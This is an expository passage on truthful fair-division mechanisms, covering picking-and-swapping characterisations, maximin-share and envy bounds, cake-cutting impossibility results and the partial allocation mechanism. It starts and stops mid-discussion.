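An organiser who does not insist on efficiency can set the quotas freely, so the first agent no longer has to take almost everything. The organiser can also use mechanisms that do not use quotas. In 2017, Amanatidis and colleagues characterised every deterministic truthful mechanism that divides all the items between two agents with additive valuations, and then worked out how fair these mechanisms can be.

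### Picking and swapping

Every such mechanism consists of a picking part, a swapping part or both. In the picking part, the organiser sets aside some items for agent 1 to pick from and offers her several bundles of them. She takes the bundle she likes best, and agent 2 gets the rest of the set. Agent 2 may also have his own set to pick from in the same way. In the swapping part, each agent starts with certain items, and the organiser has a fixed list of possible swaps.

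More formally, the mechanism divides the items into four sets, N₁, N₂, E₁ and E₂, some of which may be empty:

- From a fixed list of offers, all of them subsets of Nᵢ, agent i gets the one she values most. The other agent gets what remains of Nᵢ. No item is in every offer, since agent i would then simply own it.
- Agent 1 starts with E₁ and agent 2 with E₂. Each swap on the list exchanges a set S of agent 1's items for a set T of agent 2's, and no item appears in more than one swap. The swap takes place if v₁(T) > v₁(S) and v₂(S) > v₂(T), but not if either inequality is reversed.

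Suppose there are six items. Agent 1 can pick either a and b together or c alone. She also owns d and e, while agent 2 owns f, and the only possible swap is d and e for f. Their values are:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Agent 1 picks a and b, which are together worth 7 to her, and agent 2 gets c. The swap then goes ahead because both agents gain from it. Agent 1 gives up a value of 5 for 7, and agent 2 gives up a value of 6 for 8. Agent 1 ends up with a, b and f, worth 14 to her, and agent 2 with c, d and e, worth 13 to agent 2.

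Neither agent can gain by lying. Agent 2's report does not affect what agent 1 can pick, so agent 1 could only get a worse offer by lying. In the swapping part, an agent's lie could only block a swap she would gain from or allow one she would lose from. This argument relies on additivity, which means that what an agent gets in one part does not change what she wants in the other.

The result can be inefficient. If agent 2 valued f at 9, he would refuse the swap. Both agents would then gain by exchanging d and e for c, but that swap is not on the list.

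The way a mechanism breaks ties can give agents a reason to lie. Suppose that whenever agent 1 is indifferent between two offers, the mechanism chooses the one that leaves agent 2 worse off according to agent 2's report. Agent 2 would then do better by lying about which leftovers he prefers. Breaking ties by the names of the items avoids this problem.

Amanatidis and colleagues show that the swaps on the list cannot overlap. If two swaps overlapped, the agents could disagree about which was better, and each could block the other's favourite by lying, as in the earlier example of two owners with two items each.

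### The Control Lemma

The characterisation is based on the idea that an agent can secure certain items by wanting them enough. An agent strongly desires a set S if she values each item in S more than all the items outside S combined. She controls S if she gets every item in S whenever she strongly desires it, whatever the other agent reports.

The Control Lemma says that if both agents strongly desire S and agent 1 gets all of it, then she controls S and every subset of S. The proof has three steps:

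1. Let agent 2 change his report in any way. If he now got even one item from S, he would have gained by making this report in the original situation, since that item is worth more to him than everything outside S. So agent 1 still gets all of S.
2. Now let agent 1 switch to any other report in which she strongly desires S. If she lost an item from S, she would do better by going back to her old report. So she still gets all of S, which means that she controls it.
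3. Suppose that she strongly desires only a subset T of S. She could get T by claiming to strongly desire S, so honesty must also get her T.

When both agents strongly desire the same single item, one of them must get it, because the mechanism allocates every item. If the mechanism is truthful, that agent controls the item, meaning that they can always secure it. Each item therefore has exactly one agent who controls it. This extends the earlier one-item result, in which the same agent always got the item.

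The sets that an agent controls also show how the mechanism works. In the six-item example, the largest sets that agent 1 controls are {a, b, d, e} and {c, d, e}. Items d and e are in both sets, so she owns them. The remaining items in each set form an offer, which gives the two offers {a, b} and {c}. Amanatidis and colleagues recover the parts of any truthful mechanism in this way, then prove that the mechanism always allocates items according to those parts.

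### How fair can it be for two agents?

Control of single items is enough to prevent any truthful mechanism from guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best achievable proportional share, or from keeping envy within a fixed multiple of the minimum. Suppose there are five items and agent 1 controls a. She values a at 5 and the others at 1 each, while agent 2 values a at 1,000 and the others at 1 each. Giving a to agent 2 and the rest to agent 1 would nearly satisfy both, since agent 1 would get 4 out of 9 and envy agent 2 by only 1. But agent 1 strongly desires a, so she gets it. Agent 2 then gets at most 4 out of 1,004 and envies her by at least 996. Raising the 1,000 makes his share as small, and his envy as large, as we like.

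The weaker standards, EF1 and the MMS, can be met when agents control single items, but not when an agent controls a pair. If agent 1 controls both a and b, and both agents strongly desire the pair, agent 2 gets neither. He still envies her after either item is removed from her bundle. His MMS is at least his value for the lesser of the two items, which can be far more than all the other items are worth to him.

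This leaves very few mechanisms. Each agent has a pile of items, takes her favourite from it and leaves the rest of the pile to the other agent. One of the piles may be empty. (The only exceptions are for two items, where each agent can own one and they swap if both want to.)

With two piles of two items, this mechanism is EF1. Agent 1 gets her favourite item from her own pile and the item agent 2 leaves in his. Agent 2 gets the item he picked and the one she rejected. Removing the item he picked leaves only the one she rejected, so she no longer envies him. The same argument works for agent 2. With up to three items, the mechanism is EF1 for any division into piles.

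EF1 is impossible with five or more items. One pile then has at least three items. Suppose it belongs to agent 1, and she values each item in it at about 1. She gets one of them and agent 2 gets at least two. Suppose agent 2 also picks an item from his own pile that she values at about 1, and she values the leftovers in that pile at almost nothing. She then values her own bundle at about 1, and his at about 2 or more even after one item is removed. If his pile is empty, he gets at least four items from hers, so she still envies him after one is removed.

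The best MMS guarantee comes from letting agent 1 pick one item and giving agent 2 the rest. Agent 2 always gets his full MMS, because removing one item leaves at least one of the two bundles in his best split intact. In agent 1's best split, the smaller bundle has at most ⌊m/2⌋ items (half of m, rounded down) and is worth at least her MMS, so her favourite item is worth at least 1/⌊m/2⌋ of her MMS.

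No truthful mechanism guarantees more than this fraction. If all the items are in agent 1's pile and she values each at 1, her MMS is ⌊m/2⌋ but she gets only 1. If both agents have piles, suppose agent 1's is the larger, with k items that she values at 1 each, and she values one item in agent 2's pile at k and his other items at almost nothing. Her MMS is k, but if agent 2 picks the item she values at k, she gets only about 1. Since k is at least m/2, dividing the items into two piles cannot improve the guarantee and can lower it to 1/(m − 1).

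| Number of items | Can a truthful mechanism always be EF1? | Best guaranteed fraction of the MMS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 1/2 |
| 5 | No | 1/2 |
| 10 | No | 1/5 |
| 100 | No | 1/50 |

Before 2017, researchers knew only that no truthful mechanism for two agents could guarantee each agent more than half of their maximin share (MMS), so guaranteeing some constant fraction still seemed possible. When the organiser knows the valuations, both agents can get their full MMS.

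Relaxing EF1 further does not help when there are many items. Suppose that before comparing bundles, an agent may add u items to her own and remove v from the other's. Bu and Tao (2024), in *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods*, show that no deterministic truthful mechanism meets this standard for any fixed u and v, even with two agents. (They then show that lotteries can do much better.) Their theorem follows from the characterisation:

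1. Neither agent can control more than u + v items. Otherwise, if both agents strongly desired those items and the loser valued them equally, he would get none of them. Adding u of them to his bundle and removing v from hers would still leave her ahead.
2. One agent controls at least half the items individually. By step 1, the mechanism can never give her more than u + v of these. If she values them equally and everything else at almost nothing, the other agent's advantage grows with the number of items, and eventually no fixed adjustment makes up for it.

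### Why numbers add nothing to rankings

In general, a truthful mechanism for two agents can use the sizes of the reported values. In the six-item example, agent 1 ranks c above both a and b, so the mechanism needs the numbers to determine that she prefers a and b together to c. But a mechanism with any MMS guarantee only needs each agent's favourite item in her own pile, so a ranking of the items is enough, except that an unusual mechanism might use the numbers to break ties.

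All known truthful mechanisms with a bounded MMS guarantee used only rankings, and earlier papers had listed as a major open problem whether using the values themselves could improve the guarantee. For two agents, using the values cannot improve it. The values contain useful information, but an organiser who acts on it gives the agents a reason to misreport.

### Which of these mechanisms are efficient?

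Amanatidis and colleagues list three kinds of efficient mechanism for two agents. In the first, one agent owns everything. In the second, one agent picks all the items but one. In the third, agent 1 owns a single item and agent 2 owns the rest, and the only option is to swap everything they own.

With two items, this last mechanism is the swap rule for two houses, which is efficient. With three or more, however, it can fail. Suppose agent 1 owns a and agent 2 owns b and c, with these values:

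| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

Agent 2 refuses to swap b and c for a, because b and c are worth 11 to him and a is worth only 5. But if the agents exchanged only a and b, agent 1 would have items worth 5 instead of 1, and agent 2 would have items worth 15 instead of 11. So with three or more items, only the two mechanisms close to dictatorship remain, and both are serial-quota mechanisms.

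Neutrality also narrows the truthful mechanisms to serial-quota mechanisms, but it leaves more of them possible. If the valuations have no ties, every truthful and neutral mechanism for two agents lets one agent pick a fixed number of items and gives the rest to the other.

### Any number of agents

These results do not settle what happens with three agents, or with two agents when the organiser can discard items. Discarding could make an allocation fairer, for example when one agent has several more equally good items than the other. Babaioff and Manaker Morag cover both cases by assuming neutrality and non-bossiness. They prove that a deterministic mechanism for any number of agents with strict additive valuations is truthful, neutral and non-bossy if and only if it is a serial-quota mechanism, in which agents choose in a fixed order and each takes up to a preset number of items. This holds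 even if the mechanism may leave items unassigned.

The theorem also covers many other classes of strict preferences, but each class must treat all items alike and include every lexicographic preference. An agent has lexicographic preferences if she ranks the items and, given any two bundles, prefers the one with the highest-ranked item that is not in both. Additive values of 8, 4, 2 and 1 produce lexicographic preferences because each item is worth more than all the lower ones together.

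Like Svensson's proof for one item each, this one relies on monotonicity: the allocation stays the same if agents change their reports without moving any bundle above the one they received. Slightly shortened, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose for now that the mechanism hands out everything and that preferences are lexicographic. If the allocation were inefficient, some agents could all gain by trading one item each in a circle. Say that agent 1 has x and would rather have y, while agent 2 has y and would rather have x. Let agent 1 rank the rest of her bundle first, then y, then x. Let agent 2 rank the rest of his first, then x, then y, and let everyone else rank their own bundles first. By monotonicity, the allocation does not change.
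2. Now exchange the names x and y in all these reports. By neutrality, agent 1 gets y and agent 2 gets x. Going back to the reports from step 1 only moves these items up in their new owners' rankings, so by monotonicity they should keep them. But then the same reports lead to two different allocations, which is impossible. So the mechanism is efficient, and an argument adapted from Hatfield shows that it must be a serial-quota mechanism.
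3. For other strict preferences, let q be the first agent's quota and D her favourite bundle of q items. Suppose she reports a lexicographic ranking with D at the top. The others can switch to lexicographic rankings with their own bundles at the top without changing the allocation. All preferences are now lexicographic, so she gets D. Honesty must get her something at least as good. The same kind of switch shows that she always gets exactly q items, so she gets D. The argument then repeats for the next agent and the remaining items.
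4. If the mechanism may discard items, add a dummy agent who receives whatever the others do not get, regardless of what she reports. The enlarged mechanism hands out everything and has the same properties, so it is a serial-quota mechanism with the dummy at the end. Removing her leaves a serial-quota mechanism for the real agents.

The first two steps achieve efficiency automatically because an agent with lexicographic preferences would never trade one item for two that she ranks lower, whereas the agent who valued three items at 11, 10 and 10 would.

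Dropping any of the three properties lets in other mechanisms:

- Round-robin is neutral and non-bossy, but it is not truthful.
- A mechanism could give agent 1 nothing, give her favourite item to agent 2, and give everything else to agent 3. This is truthful, because agent 1 gets nothing whatever she reports and the others' reports have no effect. It is also neutral, but agent 1 can change what the others get. If the organiser may discard items, the same trick works with two agents, by throwing away agent 3's share.
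- A fixed allocation that ignores all reports is truthful and non-bossy, but not neutral.

### What the theorem implies for fairness

Babaioff and Manaker Morag illustrate the consequences with 1,000 items and five agents. Suppose the fifth agent values only five of the items, all equally. Her MMS is one of these items, but if the first four agents pick more than four items between them, they may take all five. To guarantee every agent something, each of the first four must have a quota of exactly one. The fifth agent can then take the other 996. If everyone values all the items about equally, however, the first four still get only one item each, although an equal split would give them 200 each.

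The loss is even larger in the worst case. Suppose the fourth agent values three items at 498 each and the other 997 at 1 each. Her MMS is 498, because she could put each valuable item in its own bundle and split the rest into bundles worth 498 and 499. If the first three agents take the valuable items, she gets 1.

In general, for n agents and m ≥ n + 2 items, the best possible guarantee is

1 / ⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋

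of the MMS, which for two agents is the same bound as before. The mechanism that gives everyone one pick and the last agent the rest achieves it. With known valuations, by contrast, 7/9 is possible.

EF1 is possible only if the organiser hands out at most n + 1 items to the n agents and discards the rest. Each agent before the last can have at most one item, since an agent who picks two may take the only two that a later agent wants. The last agent can have at most two, because with three she would still have two after losing one, while an earlier agent who values all the items about equally has only one. Two is acceptable because each earlier agent preferred their own item to either of hers. With five agents and 1,000 items, the organiser must discard at least 994, whereas honest round-robin discards none.

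The theorem assumes that valuations have no ties, but the bounds also hold when ties are possible. Any mechanism that has the three properties on valuations without ties must act as a serial-quota mechanism on them, and these valuations are enough to produce the bad examples.

### What remains unknown

Nobody has characterised the truthful mechanisms for three or more additive agents without further conditions. The notion of control, which worked well for two agents, is not enough for three. Babaioff and Manaker Morag give an example in which agent 1 picks any one item except a. If she picks b, agent 2 picks one item next and agent 3 gets the rest. If she picks anything else, agents 2 and 3 swap roles. The mechanism is truthful and non-bossy, but no agent controls a. Agent 1 can never have it, and when all three agents want it most, her choice among the other items decides whether agent 2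 or agent 3 gets it.

Amanatidis and colleagues describe a large family of truthful mechanisms for several agents. Each agent picks from her own set, the agents carry out swaps that may involve more than two of them, and a smaller mechanism of the same type divides what each agent leaves behind. The choice of smaller mechanism can depend on which items are left. Every mechanism in the family is non-bossy, so the family leaves out truthful mechanisms that are bossy.

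Babaioff and Manaker Morag leave open whether similar fairness limits hold for more than two agents without neutrality, or for neutral mechanisms that are bossy. A fair deterministic mechanism for three agents could still exist if it treated items differently according to their names, or if some agents could change what others receive without changing their own allocation. A full description of the mechanisms for preferences with ties is also missing. One complication is that an agent who does not value some items may not want to use her whole quota.

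### Do the worst cases mislead?

All these limits come from carefully chosen valuations, such as those of an agent who wants only the five items that others take. An organiser might reasonably care more about typical cases. In *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations*, Halpern, Psomas and Zhang (2026) study agents whose values for each item are independent random draws from the same distribution. They measure a mechanism by its expected welfare, the sum of the agents' values for their own bundles, as a fraction of the expected maximum, which is reached by giving each item to the agent who values it most.

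For two agents, they prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than

(2 + √2)/4 ≈ 0.854

of the maximum for every distribution. The proof uses the characterisation from 2017 and a distribution with rare jackpots. An agent values an item at 0 with probability about 0.41, at 1 with probability about 0.59, and very occasionally at an enormous amount. The jackpots are so rare that they add only 0.41 to the average value of an item, which is therefore 1.

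The best allocation gives both agents their jackpots, which contribute about 0.83 per item, averaged over all items. Any other item is worth 1 unless both agents value it at 0, and these items contribute another 0.83. The maximum is therefore about 1.66 per item.

When agent 1 picks, she can keep her own jackpots, which add 0.41 per item. Any other item is worth at most 1 if she keeps it. If she leaves it to agent 2, it is worth 1 on average, because she picks without knowing his values. The total is at most 1.41 per item, or 85.4% of the maximum. A one-for-one swap yields about 1.33 per item, and larger swaps also stay below 1.41 because they move a whole bundle or nothing.

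One mechanism achieves the bound by letting agent 1 pick about 29% of the items and giving agent 2 the rest. As the number of items grows, this guarantees 85.4% of the maximum for every distribution, and the organiser does not need to know which one applies.

The same number appears in a well-known problem where a gambler sees two random prizes one after the other and must accept or reject the first before seeing the second. With the right strategy, the gambler's expected prize is always at least 85.4% of that of a prophet who foresees both. Picking a fixed share of many items is almost the same as taking every item above a certain value, so each item works like one round of the game. Agent 1 takes it if it is good enough for her, and otherwise it goes to agent 2, whatever he thinks of it. Halpern and colleagues use the version with more prizes to get a truthful mechanism that guarantees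 about 74.5% for any number of agents.

Letting agent 1 pick only 29% of the items can leave her envious, for example when all the items are worth about the same. An organiser who knows the distribution of values can instead let her pick slightly less than half the items whenever the 29% rule is not reliably envy-free. In those cases, this gives at least 87.5% of the maximum and is envy-free with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of items grows. Agent 1 is content because she has her favourites, and agent 2 is content because he gets more items and her picks don't depend on his values.

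For instance, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, agent 1 values the half she picks at about 0.75 per item and the other half at about 0.25. Agent 2 values both halves at about 0.5 per item. Welfare is therefore 0.625 per item, about 94% of the maximum of 0.667.

The mechanisms that do well on average are quite different from those that do best in the worst case. Letting an agent pick nearly half the items does well on average, but it gives her control of large sets of items, so the mechanism has no MMS guarantee. The mechanism with the best guarantee lets her pick only one item, which would usually be a terrible result for her if there were 1,000 items to divide.

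If honesty only has to be a Bayesian equilibrium, the loss of welfare almost disappears. Halpern and colleagues give a mechanism that comes as close to maximum welfare as the organiser likes and is envy-free with high probability. This mechanism also works without the organiser knowing the distribution.

So requiring truthfulness does much less harm in typical cases than the worst-case bounds suggest, if the model fits. The envy result needs many items, which is realistic for a company allocating computing time but not for heirs with a dozen pieces of furniture. More importantly, the model assumes that agents' values are independent, but students tend to want the same popular courses, and heirs often want the same valuable painting. If the two agents had the same values, the half that agent 1 picked would be the better half for agent 2 as well. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, agent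 2 would value agent 1's bundle at almost three times his own.

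## Truthful division of goods that can be split

Most of the impossibility results so far concern items that must go whole to one agent. Server time, land and company shares can be split, and giving each of the n agents 1/n of every such good is always truthful and fair. Nobody can gain by lying, because reports don't affect the division, and nobody envies anyone else, because all the bundles are the same. If valuations are additive, so that half of a good is worth half as much as the whole, each agent gets exactly her proportional share.

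Equal division ignores what agents want. Suppose agent 1 values good a at 99 and good b at 1, while agent 2 values a at 1 and b at 99. Equal division gives each agent a value of 50, but each would get 99 by taking the good they prefer. With n agents who each care about a different good, everyone gets about 1/n of what they could have had. The agents could trade afterwards, but each would have a reason to understate how much they wanted the other's share.

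### Efficient exchange between two people

Zhou (1991) proved in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies* that, even when goods can be split, every truthful and efficient mechanism for dividing a fixed stock of them between two agents is dictatorial, meaning that the same agent always gets everything. The theorem assumes that agents may have any continuous preferences under which more is always better and a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either.

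*Strategy-proofness versus efficiency on restricted domains* (Schummer 1997) showed that two severe restrictions on preferences do not help, even though they leave agents fewer possible lies. The first allows only homothetic preferences, meaning that an agent who prefers one bundle to another also prefers twice the first to twice the second. The proof for this case uses agents who want goods together, so Schummer also studied linear preferences, which come from additive valuations and rule out such agents, and found the same result.

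A short argument shows why for two goods, a and b, and linear preferences. Let rᵢ be the amount of b that agent i would give up for one unit of a.

1. Suppose r₁ is greater than r₂. Efficiency then requires that agent 1 get no b until she has all of a, since otherwise both would gain by trading some of her b for some of his a. Her possible bundles form a ladder that starts with nothing, rises to all of a, and then adds more and more of b. She always prefers a higher rung. So while r₂ stays fixed, every r₁ above it must put her on the same rung, or she would sometimes lie to climb.
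2. Agent 2's possible bundles form a ladder too, so his report cannot change the allocation either while r₂ stays below r₁. Agent 1 therefore gets one particular bundle, P, whenever r₁ is greater than r₂. By the same reasoning, she gets one particular bundle, Q, whenever r₁ is smaller, and on that ladder she gets b first.
3. If r₁ is just above r₂, she must like P at least as much as Q, which she could get by reporting a lower number. If r₁ is just below r₂, she must like Q at least as much as P. So P and Q are equally good when the two rates are equal. This holds at every rate of exchange between a and b, which is possible only if P and Q are the same bundle.
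4. The only bundles on both ladders are nothing and everything.

Ju (2000), in *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency in exchange economies*, identified general properties of preferences that lead to dictatorship with two agents. The result covers two people who trade consumption now for consumption later, and two who share risks. Nobody was a dictator in the earlier flour and bread example because flour turned into bread at a fixed rate, whereas in pure exchange the rate has to come from the agents' reports.

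With three agents, some truthful and efficient mechanisms have no dictator, but they can be just as unequal. For instance, agent 3's report could decide whether agent 1 or agent 2 gets everything.

### Cutting a cake

If the organiser gives up efficiency, she can use equal division again, at least when she knows what the goods are, which she does not in cake-cutting. The cake represents a single good that varies from place to place, such as a strip of land or a day of computing time, and is modelled as the interval from 0 to 1. Each agent has a density, which gives her value per unit of length at every point. Her value for a piece is the area under the density over that piece. The results below mostly use piecewise-constant densities, which change at only finitely many points.

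The oldest method for two agents is cut and choose. One agent cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, and the other takes the piece he prefers. Each gets at least half of the cake by their own valuation. The chooser has no reason to lie, but the cutter may have one. *Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which the cutter likes all of the cake equally and the chooser wants only the cherry at the left end. An honest cut leaves the cutter with half, but if the cherry takes up 5% of the cake, she can get 95% by cutting just to the right of the cherry.

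This lie is risky, because a chooser who also liked all of the cake equally would leave her with the 5%. *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (Bu, Song and Tao, 2021) uses such risks to define a weaker form of truthfulness, which allows a profitable lie only if it could also leave the liar with less than her proportional share. The paper constructs an envy-free mechanism that meets this standard and shows that two classic procedures for more than two agents do not. But the standard offers little protection against lying when the agents know each other's tastes.

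### Protocols that ask questions

An agent can't easily write down a value for every point of a cake, so in cake-cutting procedures the organiser usually asks questions instead. In the Robertson–Webb model, the organiser can ask an agent to mark the point where the cake to the left is worth a given amount, or to say how much the cake up to an existing mark is worth. The organiser then hands out the pieces between the marks.

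In *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting*, Brânzei and Miltersen (2015) proved that every deterministic truthful protocol of this kind for two agents always gives the whole cake to the same agent. With three or more agents, at least one always gets nothing. The theorem assumes that the agents are hungry, meaning that they value every part of the cake, and that only the agents mark the cake.

Brânzei (2015), in *Computational Fair Division*, gives examples that show why these conditions matter:

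- If the organiser can make her own cuts, she can give the left half to one agent and the right half to the other, whatever they want.
- If agents may not be hungry, agent 1 can cut the cake into two pieces she values equally. Agent 2 gets both if he wants some of each. Otherwise agent 1 gets the piece that is worthless to him.
- With three agents, agent 1 can cut, agent 2 can choose, and agent 3 can take the other piece. This is truthful and has no dictator, but agent 1 gets nothing.

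The proof relies on a protocol that makes no cuts of its own having no fixed scale for measuring positions on the cake. Brânzei and Miltersen first show that if a truthful protocol ever gives everybody something, there is also one that does so and depends only on the reported values, not on where the marks are. Take an outcome of that protocol in which everybody gets something, and let agent 1 be the first to make a mark. Other densities would lead to the same answers but spread the marks so that one of agent 1's pieces covered nearly the whole cake. Suppose the other agents plan to answer according to those densities if agent 1's first mark fits them, and honestly otherwise. Agent 1 then does better by lying. In cut and choose, this would be like agent 1 cutting at 0.95 and the chooser claiming to prefer the small piece.

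The other agents have no obvious reason to follow a plan that reacts to what agent 1 does, but a dominant strategy must be best against every plan. In a direct mechanism, agent 2's report cannot react to agent 1's, so truthful reporting has to be best against fewer plans. Direct mechanisms could therefore still be both truthful and fair.

### Why equal division fails for a cake

Chen and colleagues asked whether any deterministic direct mechanism is truthful and proportional for piecewise-constant densities, having found one for agents who value each part of the cake either fully or not at all. Bu and colleagues proved that the answer is no. No such mechanism exists even for two hungry agents, and even if the organiser may throw cake away. (Lotteries over divisions avoid the problem.)

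If the organiser divides the cake wherever somebody's reported density changes and then splits each segment equally, an agent can sometimes gain by lying, because the lie changes the segments. Suppose the organiser gives agent 1 the left half of every segment and agent 2 the right half. Agent 1's density is 1.8 on the left half of the cake and 0.2 on the right, while agent 2's is 1 everywhere. If agent 1 is honest, the organiser divides the cake in the middle, and agent 1 gets a quarter of the cake from each side, worth 0.5 in total. If agent 1 claims to like all of the cake equally, there is only one segment, and agent 1 gets the left half of the cake, worth 0.9. With separate goods, an agent can't change the division this way, because the organiser knows where one good ends and the next begins.

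The general proof compares six cases. It divides the cake into four parts of equal length, A to D, and uses a very small number ε:

| Case | Agent 1's density on A, B, C, D | Agent 2's density on A, B, C, D | Agent 1 must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | A and B |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | A and B |
| 3 | ½, ½, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | A and C |
| 4 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | ε, ε, 1, 1 | A and C |
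| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | A and B |
| 6 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | Impossible |

1. In case 1, each agent must get half the length. Call agent 1's half A and B together, and agent 2's half C and D.
2. In case 2, agent 1 still needs half the length. Agent 2 could get C and D by reporting as in case 1, and no other half is worth as much to him, so he gets C and D.
3. In case 3, agent 1 cannot get more than half the length, or she would make this report in case 2. If she got less than half of C and D, she would need twice as much extra from A and B to reach her proportional share, which would take her over the limit. If she got more than half of C and D, agent 2 would need a huge amount of A and B to make up for it. So each agent gets half of each side. Call agent 1's parts A and C.
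4. In case 4, the same limit on length applies. Agent 1 could get A and C by reporting as in case 3, and they are her two best quarters, so she gets them.
5. In case 5, agent 1 needs half the length, and agent 2 could get C and D, his best half, by reporting as in case 2. So he gets them.
6. In case 6, agent 1 could get A and B by reporting as in case 5, so she must get nearly all of A. Agent 2 cannot get much more than half of C and D, or he would make this report in case 4, where he gets only B and D. His proportional share is worth one and a half full-value quarters. He therefore needs about half of A, which agent 1 already has.

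With more careful estimates, Bu and colleagues show that no truthful mechanism can guarantee both agents even 97.4% of their proportional shares. They leave open whether some smaller fraction is possible. Vijay Menon and Kate Larson had already ruled out every positive fraction for the case where each agent must receive a single connected piece.

The impossibility does not hold when all the densities rise from left to right. With two agents, agent 1 reports where her density changes and gets the left half of each segment, and agent 2 gets the rest. If agent 1 is honest, she gets exactly half of her value. Hiding a change cannot help her, because the left half of the resulting longer segment is never worth more than the right half. Agent 2 gets at least half of his value because he receives the right halves. Bu and colleagues extend this mechanism to any number of agents, and it is envy-free.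 It could suit advertising slots on a web page, because every advertiser prefers slots nearer the top. The impossibility returns if the mechanism must also be efficient, even if agents need only get some tiny fraction of their proportional shares.

### Withholding goods instead of charging

An organiser who cannot charge for goods can still penalise a claim by withholding part of what the agent would have received. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) presents a mechanism based on this idea for separate divisible goods.

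The mechanism starts from the allocation that maximises the product of the agents' values, called the proportionally fair allocation. With additive valuations, agents would also reach it if they started with equal budgets and bought goods at prices that matched supply and demand. Used on its own, this allocation lets agents gain by misreporting their values. Suppose agent 1 values goods a and b at 10 each, while agent 2 values a at 10 and b at 0. The product is highest when agent 1 gets b and agent 2 gets a. If agent 1 claims that b is worth only 1 to her, she gets b and 45% of a, which are worth 14.5 to her instead of the 10 she would get by telling the truth.

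The partial allocation mechanism removes this incentive to misreport in three steps. Here x* denotes the allocation that maximises the product, and x⁻ⁱ denotes the one that would maximise it if agent i were absent.

1. Compute x* from the reports.
2. For each agent i, compute x⁻ⁱ.
3. Give agent i only a fraction fᵢ of each good she has in x*, and discard the rest, where

fᵢ = ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*) / ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x⁻ⁱ).

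The fraction measures how much her presence reduces the value the others receive. In the example, if agent 1 is honest, she doesn't reduce agent 2's value, so she keeps all of b, which is worth 10 to her. If she lies, agent 2's value falls from 10 to 5.5, so agent 1 keeps only 55% of her larger bundle, and that share is worth about 8 to her.

To see that honesty is always best, multiply her value for her bundle in x* by fᵢ. What she ends up with is

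vᵢ(x*) · ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*) / ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x⁻ⁱ).

Her report does not affect the denominator. The numerator is her true value times the values the others report, which is what the mechanism maximises if she is honest. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism works the same way, with sums instead of products and a payment instead of a withheld share. The argument requires only that a fraction of a bundle is worth the same fraction of the bundle's value. This is true for additive valuations, and also for an agent who needs processors and memory in a fixed ratio.

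### How much the withholding costs

Cole and colleagues prove that every agent keeps at least 1/e, or about 36.8%, of her value in x*. The proof relies on a property of x*: in a move to any other allocation, the agents' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. If agent i leaves, she loses 100%, so the others' gains add up to at most 100%. The product of their values grows most when they share this gain equally, so

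fᵢ ≥ 1 / (1 + 1/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹,

which falls towards 1/e as n grows. No truthful mechanism can guarantee more than (n + 1)/(2n):

| Number of agents | Guaranteed by partial allocation | Upper limit for any truthful mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 44% | 67% |
| 10 | 39% | 55% |
| Very many | 37% | 50% |

The limit for two agents comes from a case with 2k ordinary goods, worth 1 each to both agents, and one favourite good for each agent, worth about 2k to her and 1 to the other. In x*, each agent gets her favourite and half the ordinary goods, worth about 3k to her in total. If agent 1 claimed to value all goods equally, x* would give her everything except agent 2's favourite. A mechanism that guaranteed a fraction ρ would have to give her that fraction of these goods. Averaged over which good is her favourite, her share would include a fraction ρ of the favourite, so its true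 value to her would be about 4kρ. A truthful mechanism must give each honest agent at least this much value, but the two agents' total value is at most about 6k, so ρ is at most 3/4.

The guarantee for partial allocation cannot be improved, because the worst case already occurs with a single good. If two identical agents want one good, x* gives each of them half. Each would get the whole good if the other were absent, so the mechanism lets her keep only half of her share, or a quarter of the good. The organiser throws the remaining half away. With many identical agents, the organiser throws away about 63%. The mechanism is always envy-free with additive valuations, but here every agent would be better off with equal division of the whole good.

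Partial allocation does best when agents want different things. In the example with values of 99 and 1, each agent's presence reduces the other's value by only 1%, so each keeps 99% of their favourite good, worth about 98.

Cole and colleagues designed another truthful mechanism that can waste less when there is heavy competition for every good. It guarantees every agent at least the fraction min p/⌈p⌉ of her value in x*, where p is the market price of a good when each agent has a budget of 1, ⌈p⌉ is p rounded up, and the minimum is over all goods. If every price is above 10, each agent gets more than 90% of that value. They had in mind sales like Czechoslovakia's privatisation in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

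### Rules that respond to reports and waste nothing

Betting offers a way to divide goods according to agents' reports without throwing any away. Suppose forecasters contribute equally to a pool and predict which team will win a tournament, and a rule divides the pool according to their forecasts and the winner. A forecaster's expected share of the pool is the sum, over all teams, of the probability she gives a team times her share if that team wins. If goods take the place of teams, and values that add up to 1 take the place of probabilities, the same sum gives an agent's value for her shares of the goods. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2019) used this correspondence in *An Equivalence Between Wagering and Fair-Division Mechanisms* to turn betting rules that reward honest forecasts into truthful rules for dividing goods.

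The betting rules rely on proper scoring rules, which give a forecast a score once the result is known, in such a way that an honest forecaster expects the highest score. Write s(qᵢ, g) for the score, between 0 and 1, that agent i's reported values qᵢ earn on good g. Freeman, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *An Equivalence Between Fair Division and Wagering Mechanisms*, apply the correspondence to competitive scoring rules, which compare each agent's score with the average score of the others. Agent i's share of good g is

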